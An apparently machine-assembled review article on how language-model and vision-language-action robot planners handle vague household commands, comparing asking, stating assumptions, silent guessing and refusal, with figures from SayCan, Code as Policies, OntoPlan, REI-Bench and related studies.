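# How often language-model robot planners silently guess the meaning of vague household commands

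## Household commands, robot planners and what counts as a silent guess

A household robot that takes orders in ordinary speech needs a planner, the component that decides from a sentence which objects the robot will handle, where they will go and in what order. Lower-level control software then drives the motors. In many research systems since 2022, the planner has been a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, or a vision-language model, which also accepts pictures. People leave details out of their orders because they expect the listener to fill them in, so the planner has to either ask about the missing details or guess them, and the user may never find out that it guessed.

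### What a planner receives and returns

A planner usually receives the command, a description of the scene and a description of what the robot can do. The scene may be given as a written list of objects, as in *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a kitchen dataset built for testing planners on vague commands, or as a photograph. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave their planners one image, one instruction and a short account of the robot's abilities: it can look, grasp and move objects within reach, and reposition itself. *CIRRA* (October 2026), a household system, gives its language model the command, the robot's skills, the known locations in the home and the current situation.

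A planner outputs a sequence of steps. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, which returns a numbered list of ready-made skills. Other planners write program code for the robot to run. Neither format has a natural place to record uncertainty. A line such as "pick up the blue cup" specifies one cup, and it looks the same whether the choice was obvious or arbitrary.

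### Three cups and two places

Take the command "put the cup away". A white cup, a blue cup and a green cup stand on the counter, and the kitchen has a cupboard and a dishwasher. The camera does not show whether anyone has drunk from the cups. The command then has six readings, a reading being one definite meaning with all the gaps filled in:

- the white cup goes in the cupboard
- the white cup goes in the dishwasher
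- the blue cup goes in the cupboard
- the blue cup goes in the dishwasher
- the green cup goes in the cupboard
- the green cup goes in the dishwasher

Other commands also leave the amount or manner open. A robot told to add sauce to a dish could pour it in all at once or slowly.

If only one cup is in the room, the six readings shrink to two, which differ only in where the cup should go. If the user has just said "I've finished with the blue cup", the cup is clear and the dishwasher is the sensible place for it, so one reading is left. Ivanova and colleagues use a simpler command, "Put the cup on the kitchen table", which already gives the destination. A single cup in the scene then removes the ambiguity completely, and so does an earlier request for the ceramic cup, even with other cups around.

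Whether a command is ambiguous therefore depends on the scene and the conversation before it. Both AmbiK and the benchmark of Yeke and colleagues leave out earlier conversation, which keeps the test items fixed and comparable. This probably also makes their commands more ambiguous than the same words would be in a real kitchen, where someone has usually been talking about a cup before asking for it to be put away.

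### Underspecified and impossible commands

A command is underspecified when the robot could carry it out in several ways that are not equally acceptable to the user, and neither the wording nor the scene shows which one the user means. A command is impossible when nothing the robot could do would fulfill it, as with "Give me the rubber duck" in a room without one.

The duck example comes from Yeke and colleagues, whose benchmark mixes the two. Three of its eight categories are underspecified in the sense above: ambiguous referents, such as "the wooden block" when several blocks are in view; commands like "Move that over there" with no gesture to explain them; and requests that depend on personal preferences, such as one for the user's favorite drink. These make up 1,908 of the 6,069 commands, or 31%. Most of the others ask for something absent, contradictory or beyond the robot's abilities,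 and some ask for a state that already holds, such as turning off a monitor that is off. A planner could notice every missing duck and still silently pick a cup, so a single score over all eight categories is weak evidence of how often it guesses silently.

The phrase "would not accept equally" excludes choices that make no difference to the user. If the three cups are identical and all clean, nobody minds which one the robot takes first. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of robots that must choose between carrying out a command, asking and declining, reuses AmbiK's kitchen tasks but drops 55 pairs in which the choice was between interchangeable tableware, cookware, containers or tools. Its author answered the vague versions of those 55 blind and chose to carry out 45, ask about 9 and decline 1. In AmbiK, by contrast, a robot told to pour coffee into "a mug" is supposed to ask which one if the kitchen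 has a ceramic mug and a glass one. The CATWAY figures are one person's judgments, but they suggest that AmbiK would score some sensible choices as failures to ask.

### Four responses

Faced with "put the cup away", a planner can respond in four ways that a study might want to tell apart.

A planner can also ask the user what a command means. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a household planner that was told to fetch "the new juice we bought yesterday" and asked whether this meant the orange plastic one in the kitchen or the green wooden one in the bathroom. Whether asking helps depends on the reply. When the same planner asked where some coffee cups belonged, it reached the goal with a real user's answer but failed with a fixed automatic one.

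The planner can state an assumption: "I'll put the blue cup in the dishwasher. Tell me if you meant another." The robot still acts, but the user can object.

A silent guess is the same action taken without telling the user, whether or not the guess turns out to be right.

Finally, the planner can refuse, saying that it cannot carry out the command. When the command is only vague, refusing avoids choosing the wrong cup, but the user must then work out what information was missing.

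The clearest attempt to keep the middle two apart comes from outside robotics. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues removed details from questions given to research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They used GPT-5.4 mini to sort the responses into three classes. In "Ask", the agent requests clarification instead of answering. In "Assume", it recognizes the gap, states an interpretation and goes ahead. In "Unaware", it answers with no sign of having recognized the gap. On 192 responses that people had also labelled, the model's agreement with them was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

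Unaware was the most common class for every agent. On the most heavily stripped questions from one benchmark, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 18.1% of cases, stated an assumption in 7.6% and went ahead without comment in 74.3%. That 18.1% was the highest rate of asking in the study. In three of four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than Unaware ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps an agent recognizes may be harder to fill by guessing.

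"Unaware" is close to a silent guess, but the classification is based on the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer. An agent that noticed the gap only in its reasoning might therefore not be labeled unaware, even though its guess would still be silent to the user.

### Why studies merge the responses

Studies of robots often merge these four responses into two or three. Some do so because of what they set out to measure. Yeke and colleagues want to know whether the robot withholds action, so they group questions with refusals. People also find it easier to apply two labels consistently. Their four annotators agreed unanimously on 180 of 200 responses when the only choices were "act" and "abstain". The planner's design can also limit the categories. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the planner generates several options and a statistical threshold removes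 the unlikely ones. The robot acts if one option remains and asks if more than one does, so the procedure has no outcome in which the robot acts and explains itself.

| Response | Ren and colleagues | Yeke and colleagues | *CATWAY* | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | ask | abstain | ask | Ask |
| Stated assumption | act | act | carry out | Assume |
| Silent guess | act | act | carry out | Unaware |
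| Refusal | no category | abstain | decline | no category |

Merging stated assumptions with silent guesses can hide a large difference. In one condition of the research-agent study, which blurred technical terms, an agent called DR Tulu-8B never asked. It stated an assumption in 53.3% of cases and went ahead without comment in 46.7%. A two-way label would have put all of these cases under "act", although the user could see what the agent had assumed in more than half of them.

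Under Yeke and colleagues' grading instructions, a response counts as abstaining if it includes a clarifying question in an otherwise complete plan, or if it only proposes to check something first. A plan that mentions caveats and then proceeds counts as acting.

### Help rate and abstention rate

The help rate and the abstention rate recur in this literature. The help rate is the share of commands on which the planner asks a person before acting. The abstention rate is the share on which it withholds action, whether it asks, voices doubt or declines.

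If a planner receives ten underspecified commands, asks about three, refuses one, states an assumption on two and guesses silently on four, its help rate is 30% and its abstention rate is 40%. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives 70% and 60%, which a reader might mistake for the rate of silent guessing. That rate is 40%, and the subtraction gives only an upper limit. The gap depends on how often the planner states its assumptions, which a two-way label does not record.

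A high help rate does not by itself show that a planner detects ambiguity, because the planner may also ask about clear commands, for example three in ten of them. Ivanova and colleagues therefore pair each vague task with a clear version and compute separate help rates for the two.

### Tests with and without a way to ask

The evidence comes from two kinds of test that measure different things. In one, the planner has no way to ask. In AmbiK's "No Help" condition, for example, the model gives one option and the robot is assumed never to seek help. Every underspecified command then gets a guess, so the rate of guessing is 100% by design and uninformative. The experimenter can count wrong guesses but can't tell lucky ones from understanding.

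In the other kind, the planner may ask, so researchers can measure how often it guesses. Ren and colleagues use the example of a robot told to place "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system is built to ask which one is meant. The planners of Yeke and colleagues could also ask, since they answered in free text, but their standard prompt didn't mention asking and told them to be "action-oriented". "May ask" therefore covers anything from having an explicit procedure for asking to simply not being forbidden to ask.

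If a planner guesses silently on a share *g* of underspecified commands, and a share *w* of those guesses are wrong, then the share of commands that end in an unannounced mistake is *g* × *w*. For example, if *g* is 40% and *w* is 50%, it is 20%. A test that doesn't allow the planner to ask questions measures *w* over all the commands, and one that allows questions measures *g*. Multiplying *w* from one study by *g* from another is risky, though, because a planner that can ask may ask about the hard cases and guess only on the easy ones. Its guesses would then be wrong less often than a test without questions implies.

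Some benchmarks report only how much task success falls when commands get vaguer. Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, found drops of up to 36.9% when commands referred to objects indirectly. Not all the failures behind such a figure come from choosing between possible readings of a command. *VagueBench* (2026) includes failures that do and failures that don't. When "in the sink" was removed from a command to wash a cabbage, an agent failed to connect washing with the sink, which is a lapse of common sense. The agent also missed the intended spot on the counter when "by the sink" was weakened in a command about where to leave a tomato, but in that case the wording had left the place open.

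### How often people ask

How often people ask for clarification seems a natural yardstick for robot planners. *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) reports, from earlier collections of dialogue, that clarification requests range from 4% of turns in spontaneous conversation to 11% in exchanges where one person strictly follows another's instructions.

The 11% comes from CoDraw, a drawing game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and the other, who cannot see it, tries to rebuild it. Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, found 8,807 requests for clarification in 9,993 games, or 11.36% of everything the second player wrote. The second player never asked for clarification in 59.45% of the games, and in the rest, requests made up 24.36% of what that player wrote. The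 same paper cites shares of 18.64% and 26.36% from two separate efforts to label dialogues from the building game Minecraft.

These figures are shares of all turns, including clear ones, so none of them is a target for a robot's help rate, which covers only underspecified commands. If 11% of instructions were ambiguous, a person who asked about every ambiguous instruction and no others would still score only 11% as a share of all turns.

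People also disagree about when to ask. In *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024), three annotators read the same 90 moments from CoDraw games and decided whether they would request clarification at each one. Depending on the annotator, they said yes in 36% to 85% of cases. Their agreement was 0.10, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pilot was small, and the annotators were reading other people's games instead of playing, which may have made the decision harder. Still, the results give little reason to think that there is one correct human rate of asking.

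Mistakes can also do more harm in a kitchen than in CoDraw. Madureira and Schlangen assume that players ask a question when the answer is likely to be worth more than the effort of asking. A CoDraw player who puts a tree in the wrong place can move it at once, so a wrong guess does little harm. A robot that puts a metal bowl in a microwave could damage the microwave, so the same reasoning favors asking far more often.

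## How a vague command becomes a single robot action

Some robot planners score a fixed list of skills, some write a short program, and some are a single network that turns a camera image and a sentence directly into arm movements. All of them end up with one action for a vague command like "put the cup away", but they discard the other possible meanings at different points. Asking the user what they meant is only useful before the planner does this.

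### Scoring a list of skills

SayCan works from a fixed list of skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the apple". Ahn and colleagues drew up 551 of them for a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen. At each step the system computes two numbers for every skill. A language model gives the probability that the skill's label is the right next step, given the command and the steps so far. A value function, which is a network trained by reinforcement learning, estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to complete the skill if it starts now. SayCan multiplies the two:

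score = (probability that the skill is the right next step) × (estimated chance of completing it)

The robot carries out the skill with the highest score. SayCan then adds that skill's label to the plan, recomputes all the scores, and repeats the process until "done" scores highest. The multiplication relies on assuming that a failed skill makes no progress toward the goal.

Here is an invented example. Someone says "put the cup away", and the counter holds a blue mug and a white cup.

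| Skill | Right next step | Chance of completing it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the blue mug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| pick up the white cup | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.266 |

The robot takes the mug. The scores differ by 0.004, but the user only sees a robot reaching for a mug.

A small physical change could reverse the choice. If the mug's handle faced away from the robot and the chance of success fell from 0.90 to 0.88, the mug's score would drop to 0.264 and the robot would take the white cup instead, even though the user's wishes hadn't changed. When the language model is close to undecided, the ease of grasping an object can therefore determine how the robot interprets the command.

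The value function rightly removes some readings. If there is no white cup in view, picking one up gets a low score. But Ahn and colleagues show a scene with a Red Bull can and an apple where picking up either one scores high because both are present. Two cups within easy reach would probably also get similar scores, because the value function estimates what the robot can do and has no information about what the user wants.

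An early choice also shapes the rest of the plan. Once "pick up the blue mug" is in the text, the language model scores every later step as a continuation of a plan about the mug, so the near-tie doesn't come up again.

SayCan computes scores that would show a near-tie. Ahn and colleagues plot them for several decisions and suggest that such displays could make the robot more interactive, but the algorithm uses only the highest score. Ren and colleagues later used a language model's scores over several options to decide when to ask. For SayCan to ask a question, asking would also have to be on its list of skills. Each skill on that list has a control routine and an estimated chance of success, and neither has an obvious meaning for "ask which cup".

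SayCan's published results make it hard to tell how much this hurts users. The system, running on a language model called PaLM, produced a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Its plans were correct for 67% of instructions with broad nouns, such as "Bring me a fruit", and 100% of those with broad verbs. Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of possible nouns, and also report trouble with "ambiguous references", such as a request for drinks with caffeine. But a plan counted as correct if two of three raters agreed that it could achieve the instruction, so any fruit would presumably have been accepted, including one that the person asking didn't want.

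In one variant of SayCan, the language model comes close to stating its assumptions by writing a short explanation before it scores the skills. Asked for "the spicy chips", it wrote that it would bring the jalapeño ones. If the robot said this aloud, the user could object. Ahn and colleagues added the explanation step to the prompt to improve the scoring, especially for requests containing "not" or "without".

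### Writing a program

A language model can also write code for the robot to run. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave a model a few commands paired with Python programs, then a new command written as a comment. The model wrote the matching program, using ready-made functions for detecting objects and moving the arm. *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) used a similar prompt that listed the robot's actions and the objects in the home. The task became the name of a function, such as `make_dinner`, and the model wrote the steps.

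The following program is an illustration and comes from neither paper:

```python
objects = ["white cup", "blue cup", "green cup",
           "cupboard", "dishwasher"]

# put the cup away
cup = "blue cup"
pick_up(cup)
put_in(cup, "cupboard")
```

The line `cup = "blue cup"` rules out four of the command's six readings, and the word `"cupboard"` rules out one of the remaining two. The robot then runs the program as written.

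A program can also leave the choice to the object detector:

```python
cups = find_all("cup")   # three matches
cup = cups[0]            # take the first
```

Here the robot uses whichever cup the detector lists first, so the language model hasn't chosen one. The detector might list its matches from left to right or from most to least certain. That order has nothing to do with the command, and the model wrote the line before anyone knew which cup would come first.

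Published systems have faced versions of both problems. Singh and colleagues used simulated homes that each contain 115 objects, including several of the same kind. The generated programs refer to objects by plain names such as `salmon`, so some step after the language model has to choose between duplicates. Liang and colleagues avoided duplicates in their tests with a real arm on a tabletop because their vision system could not keep track of which was which. That restriction would still allow a white, a blue and a green cup, all of which fit "the cup".

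ProgPrompt's programs check the physical conditions for an action. Before the robot grabs the salmon, for instance, the program tests whether the robot is close to it and, if not, sends the robot to find it. Other checks test whether the robot is holding something or whether the microwave is open. A robot standing next to the wrong cup would pass these checks, because they don't test which cup the user meant.

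Repeating a command may not reveal that it is ambiguous. Liang and colleagues set their model to always choose the most probable next piece of text, so the same prompt should produce the same action. Singh and colleagues let the output vary, but each run still settled on one dinner when the command was "make dinner". Their system produced plans for cooking salmon, sometimes with bell pepper or lime and sometimes with fruit on the side, and in a different home it cooked chicken. They discuss this variation as a problem for automatic scoring, since a test would need a list of every acceptable dinner.

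### Turning "a bit" into a number

Liang and colleagues present filling gaps in a command as a strength. They write in their abstract that robot programs written by language models can "prescribe precise values" to "ambiguous descriptions" such as "faster", depending on context, which they call behavioral common sense. In one example, the command "move the red block a bit to the right" becomes a shift of 10 centimeters. A sample program in the prompt had moved a bowl "toward the left" by 30 centimeters, so the model scaled the distance down for "a bit". In another example, the word "faster" doubles the robot's speed.

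It is reasonable to want a robot to choose a distance for "a bit" without asking, since being asked for a number of centimeters would be tiresome and a user who had pictured 8 centimeters would probably accept 10. The user can also correct the result, because the system can keep earlier commands in its prompt and handles requests such as "Undo that". Choosing between a white cup and a blue one is different because the choice can't be roughly right, as a distance can.

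Even for amounts, a planner's default value can be wrong. In simulated tests, *Code as Policies* had its lowest success rate, 38%, on instructions to place a block "a lot" to one side of a bowl. Liang and colleagues don't break down the failures. Some may be errors of direction or placement, and others may come from using a different distance for "a lot" than the test required.

The system could also speak through the robot's speaker by calling `say(message)`, and in one example the robot uses it to explain why it stopped moving. The robot therefore already had a way to state an assumption, and a user who suspected a guess could check afterwards by asking, "Which block did you move?" For the robot to ask before acting, the model would have to write a question in place of an action, and the program would have to wait for the answer. Liang and colleagues note that their approach assumes every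 instruction is feasible and that they cannot tell in advance whether a program will be correct.

### Going straight from image to movement

A vision-language-action model combines the planner and the lower-level control software in one network. It takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs numbers that control the arm and gripper. An engineer can usually see only the resulting movement, with no table of scores like SayCan's and no line of code that names the cup.

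These models learn by imitating demonstrations, and the way people collect them can make the instructions nearly redundant. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that operators usually repeat one task many times in a fixed scene. If every training scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a model can learn to open cabinets without using the instruction.

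Information theory makes this precise. Write *v* for what the camera sees, *ℓ* for the instruction and *a* for the action. The entropy *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the scene is known. It is zero if each scene always comes with the same instruction, and one bit if two instructions are equally likely. The information that the instruction and the action share, beyond what the scene already reveals, cannot exceed this uncertainty:

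*I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*)

If the right-hand side is close to zero, the words can barely improve the prediction of the action. *APT* (2026), a paper on how to train such models to follow new instructions, shows that if the uncertainty is at most ε, the best policy that ignores the words has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses them. The policy that ignores the words is also simpler, and *APT* argues that standard training is biased toward it.

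Lian and colleagues tested the idea on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained one model without the instructions and compared it with an ordinary model that received them.

| LIBERO task set | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long sets, each scene has only one task, and the model without instructions did nearly as well as the model with them, or slightly better. In the Goal set, the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. Success without instructions fell to 9.8% there, about what a policy would score by always performing the same one of the set's ten tasks.

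This is an extreme case because the model received no words in training or testing. A household robot would be trained with instructions and then receive one that leaves something out. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) came closer to that situation in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They took models trained with instructions and tested them in some runs with an empty instruction and in others with one that named the wrong object.

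| Model | Object: correct | Object: empty | Goal: correct | Goal: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

Without an instruction, all four models succeeded more often when the scene pointed to one task, but the size of the difference varied widely. In the Object set, removing the instruction barely affected OpenVLA-OFT's success rate but cut π0.5's by about two thirds. Similarly, when the instruction named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5 still completed the scene's original task in 50% of Object runs, but in no Goal runs. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

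A fifth model, SmolVLA, failed all 500 Object runs when given an empty instruction but succeeded in 89.2% of runs with the correct one. On the easy tasks of another benchmark, MetaWorld, a separately trained version of SmolVLA scored 82% without an instruction and 85% with one. How much a model relies on the scene seems to depend on its training as well as its design.

Grant and colleagues also found that these models' internal activity reflects the instruction, even though the prompt often made little difference to their behavior. A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from that activity with over 99% accuracy.

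Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where an arm goes when it fails, as success rates don't. They kept a familiar scene unchanged and asked six models for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location used in the scene's usual task. The three π-family models went mostly to where the requested object had stood during training, whether or not it was still there. SmolVLA's result is surprising because the model failed in another study when given empty instructions. It may need a normal-looking instruction to act at all but make little use of the content. The two studies may also have tested differently trained versions.

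Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause in π0.5. In 200 runs with a moved object, the unmodified model reached the object 29 times by a strict count. The instruction can influence the movement directly or through the image, which helps the model locate the named object. Blocking the route through the image cut successes to 0, while blocking the direct route raised them to 64. So the model had some ability to find the object, but a learned link between the instruction and a familiar place often overrode it.

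A single word can become tied to a movement in the same way. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which red and blue objects could be at the top or the bottom. GR00T-N1.6 followed every instruction about position but only 5% of those about color, where random choice would give 50%. In training, "red" was paired with a downward movement, and the model moved down even when the red object was at the top.

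The instructions in all these tests were clear, empty or deliberately wrong. None was vague in the way that "put the cup away" is, so applying these results to vague household commands is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. If a model sometimes repeats a pattern from its training when the instruction specifies an object, it will probably do so when the instruction doesn't. A robot trained in a kitchen where the demonstrator always cleared the cup beside the sink would probably reach for that cup, or for that spot on the counter.

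Better use of language would solve only part of this problem. Lian and colleagues' method rewards a model for actions that carry information about the instruction. It raised average success on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, from 55.2% to 66.5%. The method should help a robot that ignores the word "blue" in "the blue cup", but it can't supply a color that the user never mentioned.

### Adding a way to ask

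Some early planners could ask a person questions. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) fed reports about the world back into a language model's prompt while the robot worked. Some reports arrived automatically, such as a list of visible objects or a note that the last action had failed. In a kitchen version built on SayCan, the model could also ask a question mid-task. A person typed an answer, and the question and answer went into the prompt before the model chose the next step.

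The language model needed no further training to ask questions, but Huang and colleagues had to allow questions as an output, have a person available to answer them, and add the answers to the prompt. They note that a model that answers questions about images could replace the person. Such a model could detect three cups on the counter, but only the user can say which one they meant.

*Inner Monologue* shows that a planner can ask questions, but reports no help rate. The planner asked them in a kitchen case study, and the two tabletop versions included no human answers. The main kitchen comparison, over 120 runs, measured the effect of other feedback. Success rose from 30.8% with plain SayCan to 60.4% when the planner also received reports on failed actions and visible objects. Many runs included deliberate disturbances, so the improvement mostly reflects recovery from failed actions and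 is little evidence of how the planner handles vague commands.

The usual tests gave designers little reason to make robots ask questions. SayCan's raters judged whether a plan would carry out the instruction, ProgPrompt's scoring compared the final state of the home with one recorded goal, and the LIBERO results counted completed tasks. A robot that stopped to ask "Which cup?" and got no reply would fail all three tests.

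SayCan, the code-writing systems and the vision-language-action models each produce one output at a time, and that output is an action unless someone has set up the system to ask questions. One line in the prompt can be enough to permit questions, but the planner also needs someone to answer them and a way to use the reply.

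## How often the guess is wrong when the planner cannot ask

A planner that cannot ask has to guess at every underspecified command. In tests since 2023, language-model planners have guessed wrong about four to nine times in ten. Much of that spread comes from the commands the researchers chose. Some had two plausible readings, some had a dozen, and others had only one sensible reading, which the planner missed.

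### The arithmetic of a forced guess

Suppose a counter holds two bowls, and people who say "the bowl" mean each one half the time. A planner that cannot ask will be right 50% of the time, whether it always takes the left bowl or picks at random. A better language model would not improve on this, because neither the command nor the scene shows which bowl the person means. If the six readings of "put the cup away" were equally likely, any planner would be right about 17% of the time.

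People's intentions are rarely spread so evenly. Write *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ for the shares of users who mean each of *n* readings. A planner that always acts on the most common reading is right with probability

max(*p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ)

and no planner can beat that without more information. If 70% of people mean the plastic bowl, always choosing plastic gives 70%. A planner that varies its choice from run to run, in proportion to how common each reading is, does worse. It is right with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ², which is 58% for a 70/30 split.

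The 70% figure assumes that the reading the planner scores highest is also the one users most often mean. But a model's scores can also depend on things unrelated to what the user wants, such as the letter that labels an option. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose a robot's next step from lettered options, it favored D and E over A and B.

Errors also build up over a task. A planner that is right on 80% of its choices gets three independent choices in a row right only 51% of the time.

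### Lucky guesses count as successes

If a robot guesses the meaning of 100 vague commands and gets 60 right, it scores 60% on a test of task success, even though it guessed all 100 times without telling anyone. Task success therefore understates how often planners guess, and the only way to correct for this is to check what information the planner had when it chose.

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) made that check for computer-use agents, which operate websites on a person's behalf. Each agent received a request from someone wearing a camera, along with video of what that person could see. In 28 tasks, the request fitted several things in view, and the agent could find out which one was meant by asking. GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from October 2026, asked in one of the 28 and succeeded in 23.

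Chen and colleagues then reviewed those 23 successes up to the point where the agent selected an item. In 20 of them, there were still at least two plausible referents that would have required different choices on the website. Of the other three, the user's answer had settled one, the video had settled another, and the last was unclear. Across four models, the referent was still unresolved in 69 of 78 successes. All 69 received full credit because the benchmark scores only the final state of the website.

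Terra's 82% is well above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally likely referents. The people who wrote the tasks may have usually meant whatever was most prominent in the video, and the model may have picked the same thing. A user would still have had no way to tell when the model was guessing.

### Sorting food and clearing a counter

Ren and colleagues directly measured how much worse a robot planner does when it cannot ask for help. They ran two versions of a planner built on PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023. One could ask a person for help when a statistical threshold left more than one option open. The other, called No Help, always carried out the option the language model scored highest.

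In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy foods for a simulated person who liked healthy items such as eggs and fruit and disliked donuts and candy. The prompt gave only some of these preferences, so the planner had to guess the rest. In the other, a wheeled robot stood at an office kitchen counter beside recycling, compost and landfill bins, and received commands such as "place the bowl in the microwave".

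| Experiment | Version | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table sorting | No Help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Table sorting | With help | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Office kitchen | No Help | 62% | 51% | never |
| Office kitchen | With help | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |

The two success columns separate misread commands from failed movements. In table sorting without help, the plan was wrong in 59% of trials, and failed movements lowered success by only another 3 percentage points. In the kitchen, the plan was wrong in 38% of trials, and failed movements lowered success by another 11 points. Failed movements had the same 11-point effect when the planner could ask, so the improvement in the kitchen came from better plans, not better grasping.

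Table sorting looks worse partly because each trial involved three placements. If these were independent and equally hard, a 41% success rate per trial would mean that about 74% of placements were right.

The kitchen figure combines errors caused by missing information with failures of common sense. In one command, the user mentioned an apple and a bottle of water, said "it is rotten" and asked the robot to dispose of it. Water doesn't rot, so "it" must be the apple. In the microwave command, one of the two bowls was metal, so common sense again identifies the right one. Some of the 38% may therefore be mistakes that a stronger model would avoid. A stronger model would help less in table sorting, where the prompt leaves out some of the user's preferences, unless the stated preferences hinted at the missing ones.

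The kitchen results also give a rough idea of how often the robot's first choice was right on the commands it asked about. If both versions faced a similar mix of commands, then out of every 100, No Help produced 38 wrong plans and the version with help produced 13, so asking corrected 25. The robot asked about 67 commands, and its first choice must have been wrong on 25 to 38 of them and right on the other 29 to 42. A test without questions would have counted those 29 to 42 as successes.

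Ren and colleagues also ran simulated tests with colored blocks and bowls, aiming for 85% success. The methods without a statistical guarantee, including No Help, missed this target by more as the commands became more ambiguous. They came closest when the command only used an odd word, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. They did worst when the command said to put a block "next to" a bowl and the person had a particular side in mind. If four sides are equally likely, a planner that guesses will choose the right one only 25% of the time, by the arithmetic above.

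### A planner told to make assumptions

*OntoPlan* tested a GPT-4o planner on ten ambiguous tasks in which only the user knew the missing information. The planner could ask questions, but in one condition every question received the same automatic reply: "Do not ask follow-up questions. Make reasonable assumptions and continue planning." The planner reached the goal in 1 of the 10 tasks in that condition, compared with 8 when a person answered its questions.

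Under the automatic reply, *OntoPlan* returned a plan in 8 of the 10 tasks. The robot could carry out all 8 plans in simulation, but 7 were based on wrong guesses and led to the wrong result. Dropped or hidden objects can't explain these failures, because the tests used no physical arm and the planner had complete information about the house.

The number of possible readings varied widely by task. For "Bring the book I was reading yesterday from the living room to my room", the planner found three candidate books and four bedrooms. That makes 12 readings, with an 8% chance of guessing right if all are equally likely. A request to take a vase to "my bedroom" could have meant any of four bedrooms. The planner succeeded only on the request for the new juice, which had just two candidates.

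In two of the tasks, the right answer wasn't among the options the planner offered. When asked to fetch "the thing that broke while cooking yesterday", it suggested a kitchen drawer or a vegetable basket, but the person meant the oven. When asked to put some shoes back in their original place, it offered two closets, but the person wanted them on a bookshelf. A planner choosing from its own list would have been wrong every time, however well it ranked the options.

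An error rate of nine in ten is probably close to the worst case, because these commands depend on what the user read, bought or broke the day before, which no planner could work out from the scene. The estimate is also imprecise, since one success in ten tasks is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. *OntoPlan* presents the ten tasks as a way to examine behavior, not as the basis for a statistical claim.

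The same work also tested two other language-model planners, SayPlan and DELTA, which cannot ask questions. Neither reached the goal in any of the ten tasks. Each returned no plan in five of them, so at most five of each planner's failures can be wrong guesses.

The results were less extreme on a larger set of 150 ordinary commands. The automatic reply was also used here, and *OntoPlan* failed on 17 commands. In 13 of these, or about 9% of the whole set, the planner chose the wrong object or place. For example, it took "the study" to be a bedroom when the house had a home office, and in another task it chose the wrong one of two dining tables. Again, the robot could carry out every plan the planner returned.

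### Commands that the conversation already settles

Taking "the study" for a bedroom misreads a fairly clear command, and REI-Bench measures many misreadings of this sort. Jiang and colleagues built the benchmark from ALFRED, a collection of household tasks for a simulated robot, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. They kept only tasks that one planner, LLaMA3.1-8B running in the SayCan framework, had already completed from clear instructions. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a conversation to precede each instruction and made the wording vaguer.

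The wording has three levels. In the clearest, the user names the object throughout. In the middle level, the instruction refers to it vaguely, with "it" or a description, but the earlier conversation names it. In the vaguest, the conversation is also vague after the first mention. Each level comes with three kinds of conversation: a complete one, one with distracting names such as a family friend called "Mug Star", and one with distracting names and some relevant information missing. That makes nine levels of vagueness and 2,700 examples, from which Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 tasks for testing.

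The study tested 12 planners, which combined six small language models from 2024 with four planning frameworks. It used small models because a robot can run them on board. All 12 planners did worse as the wording became vaguer, including those that used a formal planner or a structured memory.

For three of the models, Jiang and colleagues separated failures where the planner missed the target object from those where it identified the right object but didn't produce a working sequence of actions. The table shows how often each model missed the target when it had the complete conversation.

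| Model | Object named throughout | Instruction vague | Instruction and conversation vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.1% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 22.6% | 38.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek | 28.6% | 40.8% | 57.8% |

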